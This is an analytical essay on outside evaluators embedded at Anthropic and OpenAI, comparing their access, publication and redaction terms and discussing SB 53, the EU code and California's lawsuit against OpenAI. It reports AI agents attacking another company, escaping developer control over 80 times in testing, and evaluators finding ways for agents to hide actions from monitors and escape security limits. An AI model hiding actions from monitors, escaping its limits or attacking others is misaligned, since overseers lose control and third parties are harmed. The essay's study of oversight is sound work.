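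An outside tester who receives a finished model can find out what it does wrong. An evaluator embedded in the company may also learn what the staff already knew and whether they followed their own procedures.

Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators for the whole industry in an essay of 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR.

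Both companies had already tried something smaller with METR. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and METR announced the results in March. OpenAI's pilot ran from 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one person. The two worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

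METR and Redwood had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security limits and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to the Hindustan Times. Under the terms of the pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't judge how much is missing. Some secrecy was sensible because a detailed account of how to blind a monitor would help an attacker, and perhaps a model that read it. But OpenAI could safely have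 told readers how many findings it had removed and the general reason for each.

Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

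That comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and invited it in.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

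### Who controls access, publication and termination

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Two, for three weeks | Six, for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Internal code, documents and some staff | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
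| What they may publish | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, without Anthropic's approval | A broad summary | Two reports |
| Redactions by the company | Narrow categories only | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Whether they may discuss redactions publicly | Yes, and they may contest them | Not independently | Yes, including how redactions affect the conclusions |

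OpenAI has more control over access than Anthropic. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can suggest candidates, and OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to others.

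Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. With access to Slack, evaluators could see what staff told each other in May, before anyone knew that the agents would attack another company, as well as what employees are willing to tell an outsider in an interview.

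Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can use information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so even a frank interview may produce nothing Apollo can publish. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. The right is a real gain over the summer pilot. A company that refuses to confirm statements will look worse than one that confirms them all, even if readers never learn what the statements were.

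The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who learns an unreleased design at one company may work at a competitor next year. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks justify secure laptops and cooling-off periods more than they justify withholding architecture from evaluators altogether, because a model's design can determine whether anyone can monitor it, as the researchers dismissed by OpenAI had warned.

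The companies also seem free to end these arrangements. They provide the offices, devices and accounts, and no reported term prevents either company from closing the accounts early or declining to renew. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) described an earlier voluntary pilot with several companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time. In the report itself, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies and that future assessments needed clearer standards for disclosure.

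METR is better placed than most evaluators to refuse poor terms. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and a public refusal would embarrass a company that had promised openness. But refusing would also cut METR off from the company's internal systems, which it can't study from outside. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication before Anthropic became more flexible in the talks. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, after Altman's pledge, auditors were still negotiating with the company for small improvements in access.

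Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. The veto is particularly unfortunate because Anthropic's most embarrassing lapse, which it recently disclosed, was on this subject. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review.

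Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Even if Goodfire's work is excellent, it may be more like a contractor's than an auditor's.

### A safety team that asks for 2,000 chips and gets 200

In a hypothetical case, a safety team wants 2,000 chips to study whether next year's models will hide their reasoning. The head of research gives it 200 and assigns the rest to a new product. The company has never promised the team a specific number of chips, and its current models pose no imminent danger. The team's leader thinks the decision is reckless.

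SB 53 gives her little help. She may tell the directors through the anonymous channel if she honestly believes there is a specific and substantial danger, but it is hard to show that a danger from models that don't exist yet is specific. She has a stronger case if the shortage makes the company break a promise. For example, if its framework commits it to testing every model for hidden reasoning, and 200 chips are too few to do so, the budget decision has led to a violation.

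The rule against misleading statements could also help. If the company announced that it was using 20% of its compute to prevent catastrophic risks while actually using 2%, the Attorney General could argue that it had made a false statement about how it manages those risks. A promise about the next four years would be harder to call false after ten months, and the act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

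Even then, the fine might be small compared with the cost of the chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, so $1 million would rent them for 25 hours. A court could find several violations, and the bad publicity might matter more than the money, but a company that wanted to keep the chips could easily afford to pay.

The EU code is the closest to her complaint because it refers to computing power. She could ask the board what it considers appropriate and why, but she would need a board member who wanted to pursue the question. The Commission is unlikely to settle an argument about 1,800 chips unless it can connect them to a duty under the Act. The board committee in the White House accord might also listen, but no law obliges it to act.

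If she worked at Anthropic, she could tell METR that her safety team had asked for 2,000 chips and received 200, because the three exclusions don't cover the allocation of compute. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. It couldn't provide the missing chips, but it could report the shortfall, which nobody could do openly for Superalignment.

At OpenAI, the same conversation would probably fall outside the subjects agreed with the evaluators. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closer to this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment that includes how test results inform decisions to release models. That assessment would still be about releases, while her dispute is about research for models the company hasn't built.

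### Enforcement and protected disclosures so far

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the state's first major case against a frontier developer over loss of control of its models. In his office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The first page of the lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law.

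Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers dangerous, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could change how the company operates much more than a $1 million penalty would. A judge might require monitoring of every test, even if a manager wanted to save compute by skipping it. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

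The case also shows how hard it can be to get information from a company, even with legal powers. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says it has received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, two METR employees with company laptops might learn more in a week than the state's lawyers did in two months, though METR could not compel OpenAI to give them access.

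No penalties under SB 53 or fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models appear to be public. Nobody is publicly known to have won a case under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Employees may still have made protected disclosures without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts their reports from public records requests.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the employee disclosures his office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. These will be the first official figures, but they will not include reports that employees made only through their company's internal channel. SB 53 requires the company to share those reports with its officers and directors, but not with the state.
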